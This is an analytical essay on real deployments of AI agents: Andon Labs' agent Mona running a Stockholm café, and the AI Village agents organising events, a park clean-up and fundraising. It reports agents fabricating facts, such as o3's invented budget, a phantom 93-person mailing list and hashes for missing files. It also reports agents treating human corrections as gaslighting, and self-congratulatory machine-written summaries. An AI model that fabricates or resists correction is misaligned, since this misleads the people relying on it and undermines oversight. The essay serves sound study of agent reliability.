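A screen in the café tracks Mona's finances from 15 March, so the setup seems to have taken about five weeks. Andon described the setup and the first two weeks of trading in a post called "Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm". According to an extract that lukaspetersson shared in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, the company had signed the lease and then "gave it to an AI named Mona".

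The table separates Mona's work from the parts that needed a legal identity or a person on site. Some entries in the third column are inferences from the fact that an agent can't be party to a contract.

| Step | What Mona did | Identity or signature | Person on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Nothing | Andon signed it | None reported |
| Electricity and internet | Arranged both, including a three-year electricity contract | A company had to be the customer | None reported |
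| Food permits | Applied for them | A company had to be the registered food business | To handle the food safely |
| Outdoor seating permit | Applied online and drew the sketch | No electronic ID needed | To see the street, which nobody did for the first sketch |
| Menu | Designed it and set the prices | None | To make the food with the equipment there |
| Wholesale accounts | Opened them for bread and pastries | A company had to be the customer | To let drivers in and unpack |
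| Hiring | Wrote the advertisement, interviewed and chose | A company had to be the employer | None, since the interviews were remote |

The company in the third column is probably Vectorview AB. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator. Mona did much of the paperwork, but every supplier and authority could look up a real Swedish company behind it.

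Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a named person. According to Andon's post, the police e-service for outdoor seating did not, so Mona could submit that application without human help. An agent can't count on this for other permits. For public events, the police tell applicants without a Swedish identity or coordination number to fill in a form instead of using the e-service (Swedish Police, *When organising an event or gathering*). An operator planning a similar business should check how each service identifies applicants before the agent starts, because a login requirement can mean that a human colleague has to complete the step.

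Hiring went smoothly. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Mona advertised on 1 April. The advertisement's first line said an AI was doing the hiring, which readers could have taken for an April Fools' joke, but about 30 people applied, according to Nextgov/FCW. That weakens Luna's argument that disclosure would drive good applicants away, although nobody knows how many more would have applied without that line.

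Mona turned down applicants with doctorates and technology jobs and chose people who could make coffee. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, had four years' experience. He dressed up for his Zoom interview, but there was only a voice at the other end. The interview lasted about 30 minutes, at least twice as long as any of Luna's.

### Orders that did not suit the café

In the first week of stocktaking, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) quotes this account from Andon's post in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

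A new human manager would have noticed the missing stove on walking in. Mona could have learned of it only from text, and apparently either nobody had given it a list of the equipment or it could no longer see the list. The suggestion about the oven also shows that an agent told about one missing appliance still needs to know what each of the remaining appliances can safely do.

After the staff reported that fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. Canned tomatoes last longer, which solved the reported problem, but they are no use in a fresh sandwich. Mona could have avoided this mistake without seeing the kitchen, because it had designed the menu.

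The Tico Times' *Sweden experiments with a cafe run entirely by AI* (2026) describes 15 kg of canned tomatoes, 10 litres of olive oil and nine litres of coconut milk on the shelf. Nothing on the menu used them. The smaller weight of tomatoes may be what was left or what the barista had put on display.

The 6,000 napkins get as much attention as the food, but they were a more defensible purchase. The café had 50 to 80 customers a day at first, so at one napkin each the order would have lasted 75 to 120 days, and napkins don't spoil. It did tie up storage space and money, which the business was short of. The order became absurd only later, when most days brought fewer than ten purchases and 6,000 napkins would have lasted more than a year and a half.

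Bread was harder to get right because Mona had to order it repeatedly. Landymore writes that on some days Mona bought too much and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson blamed the limited context window. She said that once an earlier order had dropped out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

That would explain the duplicate orders and perhaps the four first-aid kits. It doesn't explain the eggs, which were a mistake even the first time Mona ordered them. The scaffold could have dealt with the forgetting by showing Mona a list of past orders before each new one, and Claudius had an inventory list in the second phase of Project Vend. To avoid ordering the eggs, Mona would have needed the equipment list, or a rule that a barista must approve any product the café had not bought before.

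InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав'ярнею* (2026) reports a similar criticism of the instructions from Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur. He thought the problem was that someone had told the AI to run a café without giving it proper limits, not that the AI was stupid. Andon had been stricter with Claudius a year earlier, capping the size of its orders in the prompt. But limits make the test easier, and Andon wanted to find out what Mona would work out alone. It did, though this meant paying for some coconut milk.

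### What the baristas did about it

The baristas explained to Mona why the eggs were useless, and they took sandwiches off the menu when there was no bread. Grzelczak also pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop having them made ahead. When he asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead.

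Mona had the budget, so it could judge the cost of a fridge about as well as Grzelczak could, but it couldn't judge the state of a sandwich at four in the afternoon. Only a barista on site could notice that the sandwich had gone bad and throw it away. An associate professor at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, quoted by InternetUA, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Legally, the company that runs the café would be the obvious place to start.

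The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Besides the food and napkins, it held 3,000 nitrile gloves and industrial-sized bin bags. The staff used the shelf to show that they hadn't bought these things. Reporters could also photograph it, and it made the ordering errors the best-documented part of the experiment.

The shelf probably did little for Mona's ordering. Mona couldn't see it, and there is no account of anyone giving Mona a list of its contents. A shared file listing each item, the quantity and a barista's reason for rejecting it would have served the same purpose for the staff, and Mona could have read it before the next order. The file would also have included the ordinary mistakes, which a display of funny ones leaves out.

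Deliveries caused problems even when the order was right. Mona scheduled one for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, but the driver had no door code or key and nowhere to leave the boxes. Luna, which ran on a different company's model, had made nearly the same mistake with its internet installation. A scaffold could reject any delivery time when no one is on the rota.

Sources disagree about a 150-person event. Nextgov/FCW reports that Mona booked it and failed to tell the staff, while InternetUA reports that Mona warned a barista about an event nobody had planned. The Nextgov/FCW account is closer to the source because its reporter visited the café. In either case, a barista who relied on Mona's messages would have prepared for the wrong number of people.

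### Working for Mona

Mona managed the two baristas through Slack and often messaged them at midnight, although the café closes at 5 p.m. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* also mentions messages outside working hours, and Nova News describes good pay but a weak right to disconnect, the freedom to ignore work after a shift.

An agent doesn't keep working hours, so it may message people when they are off shift. Operators can easily prevent this by having the scaffold hold messages until the recipient's next shift, except in emergencies. They would have to decide what counts as an emergency, since Mona used the word freely with suppliers.

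Andon also disclosed that Mona asked the baristas to pick up supplies on their way to work and pay with their own credit cards. This is more serious than a late message because the errand is unpaid work unless someone records the time, and the employee is lending to a business that has been losing money quickly. Even if Andon repaid the full amount, a barista with little money might have found it hard to refuse the manager. A company card kept at the café would have made the request unnecessary.

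The baristas still spoke fairly well of the job. In *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*, Farrant (2026) reports that one barista praised Mona as a boss. Mona gave its team plenty of encouragement and called them "absolute legends". One barista told a local newspaper that he liked how little Mona had cared about his dialect or his lack of a doctorate. But he worried before every delivery because he never knew what Mona had ordered. He also thought middle managers had more to fear from AI than baristas did.

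Andon said it would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The good pay therefore shows that Andon found Mona's salary figure acceptable, and it probably explains some of the staff's goodwill.

Grzelczak said that by June Mona had become a different kind of manager. It had been flexible and slow to push while it ran on Gemini. On GPT-5.5, it checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, the café had none because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was also unavailable.

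GPT-5.5 took over the café when it had hardly any money left, which was a good reason to count boxes and buy less. The difference in purchases is therefore not enough to conclude that Gemini buys too much and GPT-5.5 too little. To compare the models fairly, Andon would have to give each the same balance and stock, ideally in several simulated cafés, since it has only one real one.

*AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), another entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is poor evidence of how the staff fared. According to its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, no direct harm has yet occurred, but according to its explanation, the system has directly led to violations of labour rights. The midnight messages and the credit cards are better evidence, because Andon itself reported them and had no obvious reason to invent them.

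### Sales and the remaining budget

Early coverage made the café sound busy, and later coverage made it sound nearly bankrupt. Both were accurate when they appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Customers and sales | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Late April, after one week | 50 to 80 customers a day | No figure given |
| About 2 May, after two weeks | 44,000 kronor in sales | No figure given |
| Early May | More than $5,700 in sales since opening | Under $5,000 of just over $21,000 |
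| June | Down 715 kronor by lunchtime on one day | 18,486 of 300,000 kronor, or about $1,700 |
| November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | No figure given; still no profit |

The crowds came partly to see an AI run a café, and the first two weeks' sales included one-off payments. According to Andon's post, one customer paid 9,000 kronor for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months. If Andon counted both deals as sales, they made up more than a quarter of the 44,000 kronor. The café also still had to cover the cost of beans and labour for the 300 coffees, which were already paid for.

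Mona deserves some credit for these deals, since it negotiated the price of the coffees and arranged for 300 QR codes, each good for a drink. But a customer who wants 300 coffees from an AI-run café, or a start-up that wants its name on a bun there, is also paying for the novelty.

Meanwhile, setup had used up most of the budget. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) explains that much of the spending had gone on one-time costs and that, in May, the hope was that the business would level out. But the café was still losing money in June, and by November Tuutti found that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café made in sales, which suggests that setup costs were not the main problem.

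That comparison leaves out wages. If a purchase averages 60 kronor, ten purchases bring in 600 kronor. One barista at an assumed 150 kronor an hour costs 900 kronor for the six hours the café is open, before tax, rent, coffee or the cost of running the model. At that level of sales, the café would lose money even if its manager made no more ordering mistakes.

The figures for the starting budget differ by more than exchange rates can explain. The screen showed 300,000 kronor, which Nextgov/FCW converts to about $28,000, while the May reports give a little over $21,000. Andon may have added money between the two reports, in which case the café lost more in those weeks than the reported balances indicate.

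Andon has almost certainly covered some of the café's costs since then. At 715 kronor a day, the June balance would have run out in 26 days, yet the café was still open five months later. InternetUA's article of 3 November gave the sales and balance from early May as though they were current, so a reader could easily have thought the café had $5,000 left.

### Outsiders who never agreed to take part

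Baristas took the job knowing that an AI had hired them, and most customers could read about the experiment on the wall. The café's suppliers and the police, however, had not chosen to take part. Willison thinks it is unethical to run experiments like this that "affect real-world systems and steal time from ...".

With its first application for outdoor seating, Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned it for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it. Willison considers both examples much worse than the AI Village's unwanted email to Rob Pike. He wants human operators to check any outgoing action that affects other people.

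The objection is weaker for suppliers than for the police. A wholesaler can charge for late changes or drop a customer who keeps making them, and many human café owners also panic about orders. Still, the emails took Mona almost no effort to write, while someone at the wholesaler had to read each one and work out which was the latest. If many businesses used agents like this, suppliers would have to raise their prices to cover the extra work, and careful customers would pay part of the cost.

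The police can't stop dealing with an applicant. A municipality may also have to consider the application, because it can veto the use of public space for outdoor dining, according to Bodens kommun's *Market trade and permits for public space*. Unlike Mona, a person who runs a café can go outside and measure the pavement, though people submit bad sketches too. If the police had accepted Mona's drawing instead of sending it back, they might have approved tables on a pavement with no room for them. Andon should have checked the drawing before the police had to.

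Andon could easily have checked the sketch against the actual pavement. One of its employees, who lives near the café and helps with the till and technical problems, could have photographed and measured it.

Andon does not appear to have answered Willison directly. In its post, it defends the experiment as a way to show the public what current AI can do and to start the discussion about AI employers early enough to prepare. Hanna Petersson similarly told the Associated Press that Andon wanted to see what ethical questions arise. These aims are reasonable and explain why the public might benefit, but not why a permit officer should contribute time without being asked. Andon expresses general scepticism about keeping humans in the loop in its Y Combinator profile, which suggests it would resist Willison's remedy.

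That position is about whether human checks can keep autonomous organisations safe in the long run. It is a poor reason to skip checks at a single café with two baristas, where an employee could read every application to an authority in a few minutes a week. Andon could keep the experiment informative by publishing Mona's original drafts next to the corrected versions. The police would then receive an accurate drawing of the street, and readers could still see the one Mona invented.

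## Gathering volunteers for an event and a park clean-up

Andon paid the baristas who unpacked Mona's canned tomatoes, but the AI Village's agents had no wages to offer when they recruited people for two park events, a story reading in San Francisco in June 2025 and a clean-up in February 2026. Turnout is a fair test of an agent's persuasion if someone counts the attendees and finds out who invited them. The attendance counts were incomplete, and nobody seems to have asked attendees how they had heard about the events.

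### Looking for a room for 100 people

The agents mostly chose the first goal themselves. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they wanted to write an interactive story, and after staff hinted that this was a little underwhelming for a team of leading models, they added an idea from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. They started on 16 May 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, a science fiction piece titled "Resonance", in the chat within hours, but finding somewhere to read it took weeks.

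OpenAI's o3 took charge of the venue search and began by inventing a budget. Over the next 26 days, it sent one email to a venue. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined a week into the goal, sent four. The Village ran for two hours each weekday, so the team sent eight emails in about 36 working hours, an average of one every four and a half hours.

Sonnet was negotiating with one venue when it learned that the price was $7,500. The agents had no money. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts the quote as high as $15,500. Other venues required permits, charitable status or more notice. The County Fair Building, which seats 280, requires an application 30 days ahead. o3 learned this on the goal's first day, 33 days before the eventual date of the event, so the agents could just have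 met the deadline if they had picked a date and applied that weekend.

The agents also liked a free room at the Oakland Public Library, although it closed at 5.30 p.m. on Saturdays and they planned to start at 7. When the library did not answer their emails, Opus concluded that somebody would have to phone. The agents could not speak or listen. Opus recognised this and Sonnet asked staff to make the call, but o3 said it would make the call itself. Ten minutes after Sonnet's request, a viewer in the public chat offered to phone the library, then pointed out that the agents could book online.

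On 10 June, eight days before the event, staff told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park straight away.

AI Digest suspects that the search would have gone better with one of the Claude models in charge, because o3's fabrications slowed everyone down. That is probably true of the phone call, but the Claude models sent seven of the eight emails and didn't get a room either. The agents wanted space for 100 people, and they had no money, no organisation behind them and, for most of the time, no firm date. A more truthful agent would have met the same refusals. The staff's instruction worked because a small group can meet in a park without anyone's agreement.

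### The contact list that never existed

After the park was chosen, Sonnet made a sign-up form and began advertising on Twitter. Then o3 told it to look up a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. Sonnet took the message as an instruction to create the list, and made an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the names.

People told the agents several times that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints that identify a file's exact contents) for files that weren't there. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the Village helpdesk. Sonnet's attempt included the three venues it had written to, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

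According to AI Digest's recap, the search came after the choice of park, which would mean it took up about half of the remaining working days. But the timeline shows viewers correcting the agents as early as 3 June. The agents still held a version of the belief on 13 June, when staff wrote to them about sign-ups that the agents thought their form had received and lost. Staff said that this was "categorically" incorrect, and that one agent had hallucinated it before all of them recorded it in their memories.

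In May, on its first day in the Village, o4-mini had announced that the draft story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft. Staff replied that making things up would confuse the other agents.

The design of the agents' memory explains much of how this spread. The other agents would have read about the 93 contacts in the chat as news from a colleague, and each could save the claim in its notes as a fact. In the next session, it read its own note, perhaps with no record of the source. The team soon had several memories that agreed with each other and a file with the right name, all of which traced back to one message from o3.

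Corrections were less likely to last. A viewer's statement that the list did not exist was also just a chat message, and it lasted only if the agent saved it to memory. By Binksmith's account, an agent adds each new note to the end of its memory, so the correction would have gone below the older entries about the list. The agent could easily start the next day with "recover the 93 contacts" as a task and the viewer's objection as a complication. This is partly a guess, since Binksmith was writing a year later and the scaffold may have changed. Researchers could check it against the Village's transcripts, which AI Digest has released to them.

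The four agents' days of discussion about the missing file also left a long record that they could treat as evidence. Kozobarich describes an incident that was probably this one, though she does not name the document and says the search lasted one day. In her account, the agents took the human correction as gaslighting. They could cite their logs of the search, but she observes that these proved only that they had searched. A later Village history presented the episode as the moment when agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Its author was the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which joined on 26 January 2026, according to AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*. If the document was the contact list, the episode happened seven months before that agent joined, so it had only the records to go on.

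Other agents can be misled in the same way. Kozobarich cites an experiment on what its researchers call the Mandela effect. Agents discussed checkable facts in groups where other agents offered persuasive but false evidence, and later treated the false claims as memories.

Not everything spread like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro made some decent pictures for the story but didn't share most of them and apparently forgot about them. Staff found them on its hard drive after the event. It emailed one image to the whole team, but the team ignored it. AI Digest says it is still working out why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't. The list may have spread more easily because 93 names would nearly have met the target of 100, so looking for it must have seemed more useful than almost anything else the agents could do.

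An operator could have ended the search sooner by putting the correction in the agents' standing instructions, so that it appeared in every prompt instead of scrolling away. The file in this case had no entries, so it would also help to make an agent open a file and report the number of entries before it tells anyone else to use it.

### Eight sign-ups and a host

People who wanted to come had trouble signing up. The agents made several sign-up forms that did not work for the public. o3 kept typing the links from memory and cutting them short, which sent everyone to an error page, until viewers taught the agents to copy and paste.

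Two days before the event, the agents believed that nobody had signed up. Opus then opened the form and found eight real responses. Some had come in a while earlier, and the agents could have checked the form in a minute at any point while they were searching for the other 93.

The agents also had to find a host to read the story aloud, as staff had promised only to provide someone to stream the event. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Sonnet meanwhile asked on Twitter and got a reply from Larissa Schiavo, who was working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. Schiavo describes her evening in *PRIMARY HOPE*, which she named after the agents' description of her in their planning.

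She saw the tweet on 17 June, the day before the event. She thought most people would ignore it as spam, dislike public speaking, or agree and then not turn up. She was curious, free after six and fairly comfortable in front of an audience. She also hoped to set a small precedent of a person responding kindly to a harmless request from an AI, though she was not sure it would matter to the agents.

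Sonnet answered her within 15 minutes with a good brief. Sonnet told her the time and the spot in the park, asked her to arrive by 6.30 p.m., explained that the audience would vote at three points in the story, and predicted that 20 to 25 people would come. It also promised a comprehensive facilitation guide but never delivered one.

When Schiavo didn't reply at once, the agents noted a 17-minute wait and considered sending an urgent follow-up. She then sent three emails that afternoon and heard nothing, because the agents had gone offline. She decided to go anyway. The agents came back online at 6 p.m. on the day of the event and sent her the slides at 6.08, 52 minutes before it began. The QR code they sent didn't work. She brought her own laptop, as well as a satellite internet kit because she knew the park had poor reception, and used her earphones as a microphone for the stream.

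I think this is the most important fact about the event, and it concerns Schiavo more than the agents. The agents had written a clear request but were unavailable when a volunteer would have the most questions. The two people Opus had found might have stepped in for Schiavo, but they would have had the same slides at the same hour.

At one voting point, the slide the audience had chosen made no sense. Schiavo reported this in the Village chat, the agents edited the slides, and she carried on. She also counted each vote aloud so the stream would pick up the count. Meanwhile, by her account, o3 kept insisting that it could phone her, or go to the park and read the story itself.

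AI Digest reports 23 people at the event in its recap and about 25 in its timeline. Schiavo writes "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. The best figure to use is 23, because it looks like an actual count. It is less than a quarter of the target but almost three times the number of sign-ups two days earlier.

Where the extra people came from matters a lot for judging the agents. Schiavo writes that the audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, along with others interested in AI safety. Some may have followed the Village and seen Sonnet's tweets, while others may have come because a friend was reading. One attendee said they had flown in from Austin, Texas, for the event, and politeness is unlikely to explain a trip that long. The agents later sent a survey asking how satisfied people were with the story and which cake they would like next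 time, but it would have been more useful to ask how they had heard of the event.

Pizza also arrived that evening, but not through the agents' efforts, so someone checking only whether it arrived would have wrongly credited them with a success. A viewer had suggested that the agents order food, and Schiavo asked for cheese pizza. The agents went from one delivery site to another without a credit card. Then a man from a nearby running group walked over and offered the audience some spare cheese pizzas. An attendee told Opus in the chat that it had not ordered anything.

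### Choosing parks by their complaints

By February 2026 the Village had 13 agents running for four hours a day, and staff set them the goal of adopting a park and getting it cleaned. The agents had 20 hours to prepare, spread over Monday 9 February to Friday 13 February. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, another machine-written summary, describes the week.

The agents looked for litter complaints in the records of 311, the number that residents of New York and San Francisco use to report problems to the city. They chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco, the site of the story event. The figure for Devoe Park was 260 complaints, but Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in the chat that this was the total for the park's zip code. The San Francisco figure was 23 cases in 30 days. These numbers don't show which park had more litter, and an agent that can't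 visit has no easy way to find out.

They also don't show where willing volunteers live. The agents had a small following of people who like to watch AI systems, and it would have made sense to ask them which parks they could reach. The person who helped the most cleaned a park in Philadelphia, which was on neither list.

Several agents put in formal requests for human helpers at both parks, but nobody answered. The agents then wrote safety rules, templates for recording evidence and procedures for handling volunteers, and spent hours on a Google Form that none of them could get working. They could not work out who owned it or how to see the responses. According to AI Digest's timeline, an earlier group of agents lost two full days in August 2025 to a form for another project that needed people in the physical world. That project began with a tool for calling on humans. According to Kozobarich,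 it grew in five minutes from a scavenger hunt into time capsules buried around the world, with a schedule covering 24 time zones.

The agents also had trouble with Twitter, where they tried to use two accounts that either did not exist or were not visible to the public. Sonnet 3.7, which was still in the Village that week, had gathered more than 400 followers by the end of the story event. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never posts again. If that happened here, the team lost its best way of reaching people in San Francisco because the account was missing from one agent's notes.

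### Volunteers who found the project themselves

People joined mostly because of material they came across on their own. The agents published articles about litter, and one San Francisco volunteer said the article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. Volunteers also wrote to the agents in a GitHub discussion thread. The copy of Opus 4.5 that later wrote the Village history checked this thread every few minutes and announced the number of comments. This helped it notice the first outsider quickly but could not bring in more people.

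The most useful volunteer went by the name bearsharktopus-dev. She offered to spread the request on Tumblr, a blogging site, where she wrote that the project "feels like what I've always wanted AI to be". She then organised a group of four for Devoe Park. On the Thursday, she did the project's first documented clean-up on her own initiative, at a park in Philadelphia, and sent the agents a report with before-and-after photographs.

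Her clean-up is good evidence that the agents' writing led someone to act. She gave up part of a day, nobody had asked her to go to that park, and she had no audience there. But she was unusually positive about AI, and she did her own planning after getting the idea from the agents.

By Friday, 13 people had signed up, ten for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores in San Francisco. The agents had already postponed the San Francisco event because it had too few volunteers and they had given the city's parks department less than a week to coordinate it. The department had told them that it needed three to four weeks to coordinate a clean-up.

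On Thursday Gemini 3 Pro found that all of the agents' documents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park. Anyone following them would have gone to Fort Independence Park, three miles away. The agents had copied the address into dozens of files in several places and had to correct each one. The calendar file then turned out to have the wrong date, which they had fixed once before, and spam filters held back many of the confirmation emails. If the agents had kept the place and time on a single page and linked to it from everywhere else, they would have had to check and correct the address only once.

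Meanwhile, the volunteers had agreed on the details among themselves on GitHub. On Friday, bearsharktopus-dev joked that the robots still had to figure out that "everyone's coming concentrated on saturday at noon".

The sources are much less clear about what happened at noon on Saturday, 14 February. AI Digest's summary of the goal stops on the Friday, but says the agents successfully recruited people to clean a park. Later sources describe the clean-up as having taken place. Four days afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a post, which Carrigan republished as *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, that the Village had "organized a park cleanup". AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* lists a toolkit for other organisers that the agents described as drawing on real experience at Devoe Park, and reports that on 19 February the agents added some measurements from the park to their project files.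 None of these accounts says how many people came or how much litter they removed.

The clean-up probably happened, on some scale, but the sign-ups are a poor guide to its size. The story event had eight sign-ups and drew 23 people, while at the Village's next public event, in June 2026, only about one in five of those who signed up came. At that lower rate, two people would have come to Devoe Park. The figure may well have been higher, because several volunteers had written to confirm, and people in a group of four tend to hold each other to their plans. A photograph of the group and a count of the bags would have settled the matter, and the agents had prepared templates for this kind of evidence.

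The week's results do not establish the machine-written summary's conclusion that people respond better when they choose to take part than when an AI formally asks them. The conclusion may be true, but nobody knows how many people saw the formal requests. If almost nobody did, the lack of replies has nothing to do with how people feel about being asked. Opus emailed two people directly about hosting the story event, and both said yes. They had already signed up, which is a good reason to ask existing volunteers for more help before trying strangers.

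### The June 2026 showcase

On Monday, 8 June 2026, staff told four of the Village's most capable agents to organise an in-person event in San Francisco. This time the agents had professional help from the start. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes Schiavo as an experienced event organiser assigned to assist them. She offered them two venues. They chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and she signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon somebody had paid for the venue, the date was set for that Saturday, and an invitation page was online. In 2025 the agents had needed 26 days and an order from staff to complete the same steps.

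The agents did a lot of the remaining work, including writing the programme, the printed material and several games for the guests. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the address should say 26th Street, not 29th, before the mistake got onto the flyers. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, reviewed the plans from the perspective of a shy guest who would not ask for help, and found an activity that this guest could not have completed alone. Schiavo told the agents to cut their duplicate planning documents down to one main file. Keeping a single file would also have spared them the Devoe Park corrections. She also did the shopping, got the posters printed when her own printer broke, and tested the projector and microphones in the room.

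Agents and people organised the showcase together. The agents made many of the decisions about content, but they did not set the goal, find the venues or sign for the room.

More than 70 people signed up, and 15 came to a room with space for 150. AI Digest, the operator, sent out its newsletter after the first day, and sign-ups stood at 37 the next morning, so much of the recruiting probably came through its own mailing list. The models were a year newer than those that organized the story event and their planning was far more orderly, but fewer people came.

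During the event the agents were slow to react. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its opening cue because it was condensing its memory, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent identified it as a utility knife, another as cloth or a strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle. The guests seem to have enjoyed this, but the agents' vision was so poor that they clearly needed Schiavo and her two helpers in the room.

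| | Story event | Devoe Park clean-up | Showcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 June 2025 | 14 February 2026 | 13 June 2026 |
| Notice after the agents chose the place | 8 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Main known routes to volunteers or guests | Sonnet's Twitter account; perhaps Schiavo's friends | Articles, GitHub, a volunteer's Tumblr posts | AI Digest's newsletter, an invitation page |
| Person on site | Schiavo, as a volunteer | The volunteers themselves | Schiavo, as the assigned organiser |
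| Sign-ups | 8, two days before | 10, the day before | More than 70 |
| Turnout | 23 | No published count | 15 |

### What made people more likely to come

Three events are too few to separate the effect of the models from that of the weather, the day of the week or the novelty of the first event, but the story event and the clean-up both depended on a person with friends and a free evening or weekend. bearsharktopus-dev could bring three others along because they knew her. The agents had email addresses and a few hundred followers, but people find it much harder to let down an acquaintance than an online account. An agent with limited attention would therefore do well to find one sociable volunteer early and ask that person to bring others before writing a procedure for handling the crowd.

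Such a volunteer needs answers outside the agents' usual hours. The agents stopped work while Schiavo was emailing them, and again on the Friday before the clean-up, because the Village normally ran only on weekdays. For a Saturday event, the operator should keep the agents running that day, or at least give volunteers the phone number of a person who will answer.

Settling the place early clearly saved the agents work, but the room at the showcase still did not fill. Five days is short notice for a Saturday evening event. It would have been better to settle the place on the first day and hold the event a month later, which would also have satisfied the parks department and perhaps the County Fair Building. The agents could hardly plan that far ahead when staff gave them a new goal most Mondays, so AI Digest's timetable limited turnout from the start.

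An operator could measure how many attendees an agent recruited by giving each agent, volunteer and newsletter its own sign-up link and checking off names at the entrance. This would have separated the guests who came because of Sonnet's tweets from those who came because of Schiavo, and it would have taken less effort than looking for the list of 93.

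## Asking strangers for money, answers and attention

Most people who came to the park events knew Schiavo or were already interested in the Village. The agents also asked people with no such connection for donations, survey answers, a few minutes' attention to things the agents had built and, at Christmas, some sign that a thank-you note had pleased its recipient. The smaller requests got a worse reception, largely because the agents sent them to people who had never heard of the Village.

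### The charity drive of 2025

Raising money for charity was the Village's first goal. The agents quickly chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, after looking at estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors. In mid-April they had raised $400 toward a $7,000 target that was split equally between the two charities, according to their own update on AI Digest's website. They ended up raising $1,481 for Helen Keller and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984, or 28% of the target.

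Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the fundraising work. Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap*, credits it with the first donation page, a busy Twitter account, a public question-and-answer session, a press release and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who give to charity. Its most popular tweets were about mosquito executives panicking over donations to malaria prevention, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*.

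The other agents added little. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot while it was collecting the approval points it needed to post. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, and its replacement, GPT-4.1, was so unhelpful that staff asked it to go to sleep. Several agents repeatedly typed email subjects into the address field.

Viewers in the chat took up the agents' time with requests for a video game, a Warsaw itinerary and maths exercises in Spanish, but they also corrected mistakes the agents couldn't see. Sonnet once decided to thank donors, because people who are thanked tend to give again, but it wrote to an address it had made up. A human had to explain that the address wasn't real and that debugging wouldn't make it work.

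*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that those viewers were also the main source of donations. Most of the $1,984 therefore came from people who had chosen to watch the agents and could talk to them every day. They were strangers when the campaign began, but many probably felt they knew Sonnet by the time they gave. The total is fairly good evidence that an audience will pay to see a likeable agent do well, but much weaker evidence of how people respond to an appeal from an AI they haven't watched.

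### A better team that raised less

In April 2026 the Village marked its first anniversary with a second campaign, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The agents were much more capable than those in the first campaign and included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

| | Spring 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
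| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Could viewers write in the chat? | Yes | No |
| Could agents contact strangers freely? | Yes | No |
| Largest Twitter following | Hundreds, for Sonnet 3.7 | About ten, for GPT-5.4 |

The newer agents produced far more material. They made a 29-page campaign site, two videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, guides to employers' donation-matching schemes and a poem that would unlock at $500. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* calls the effort "genuinely impressive", but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the fundraisers, wrote that summary.

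Much of the promotion never reached people who could donate, because the agents aimed most of their appeals at other AIs. They had spent the week before the campaign talking to AI agents outside the Village. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

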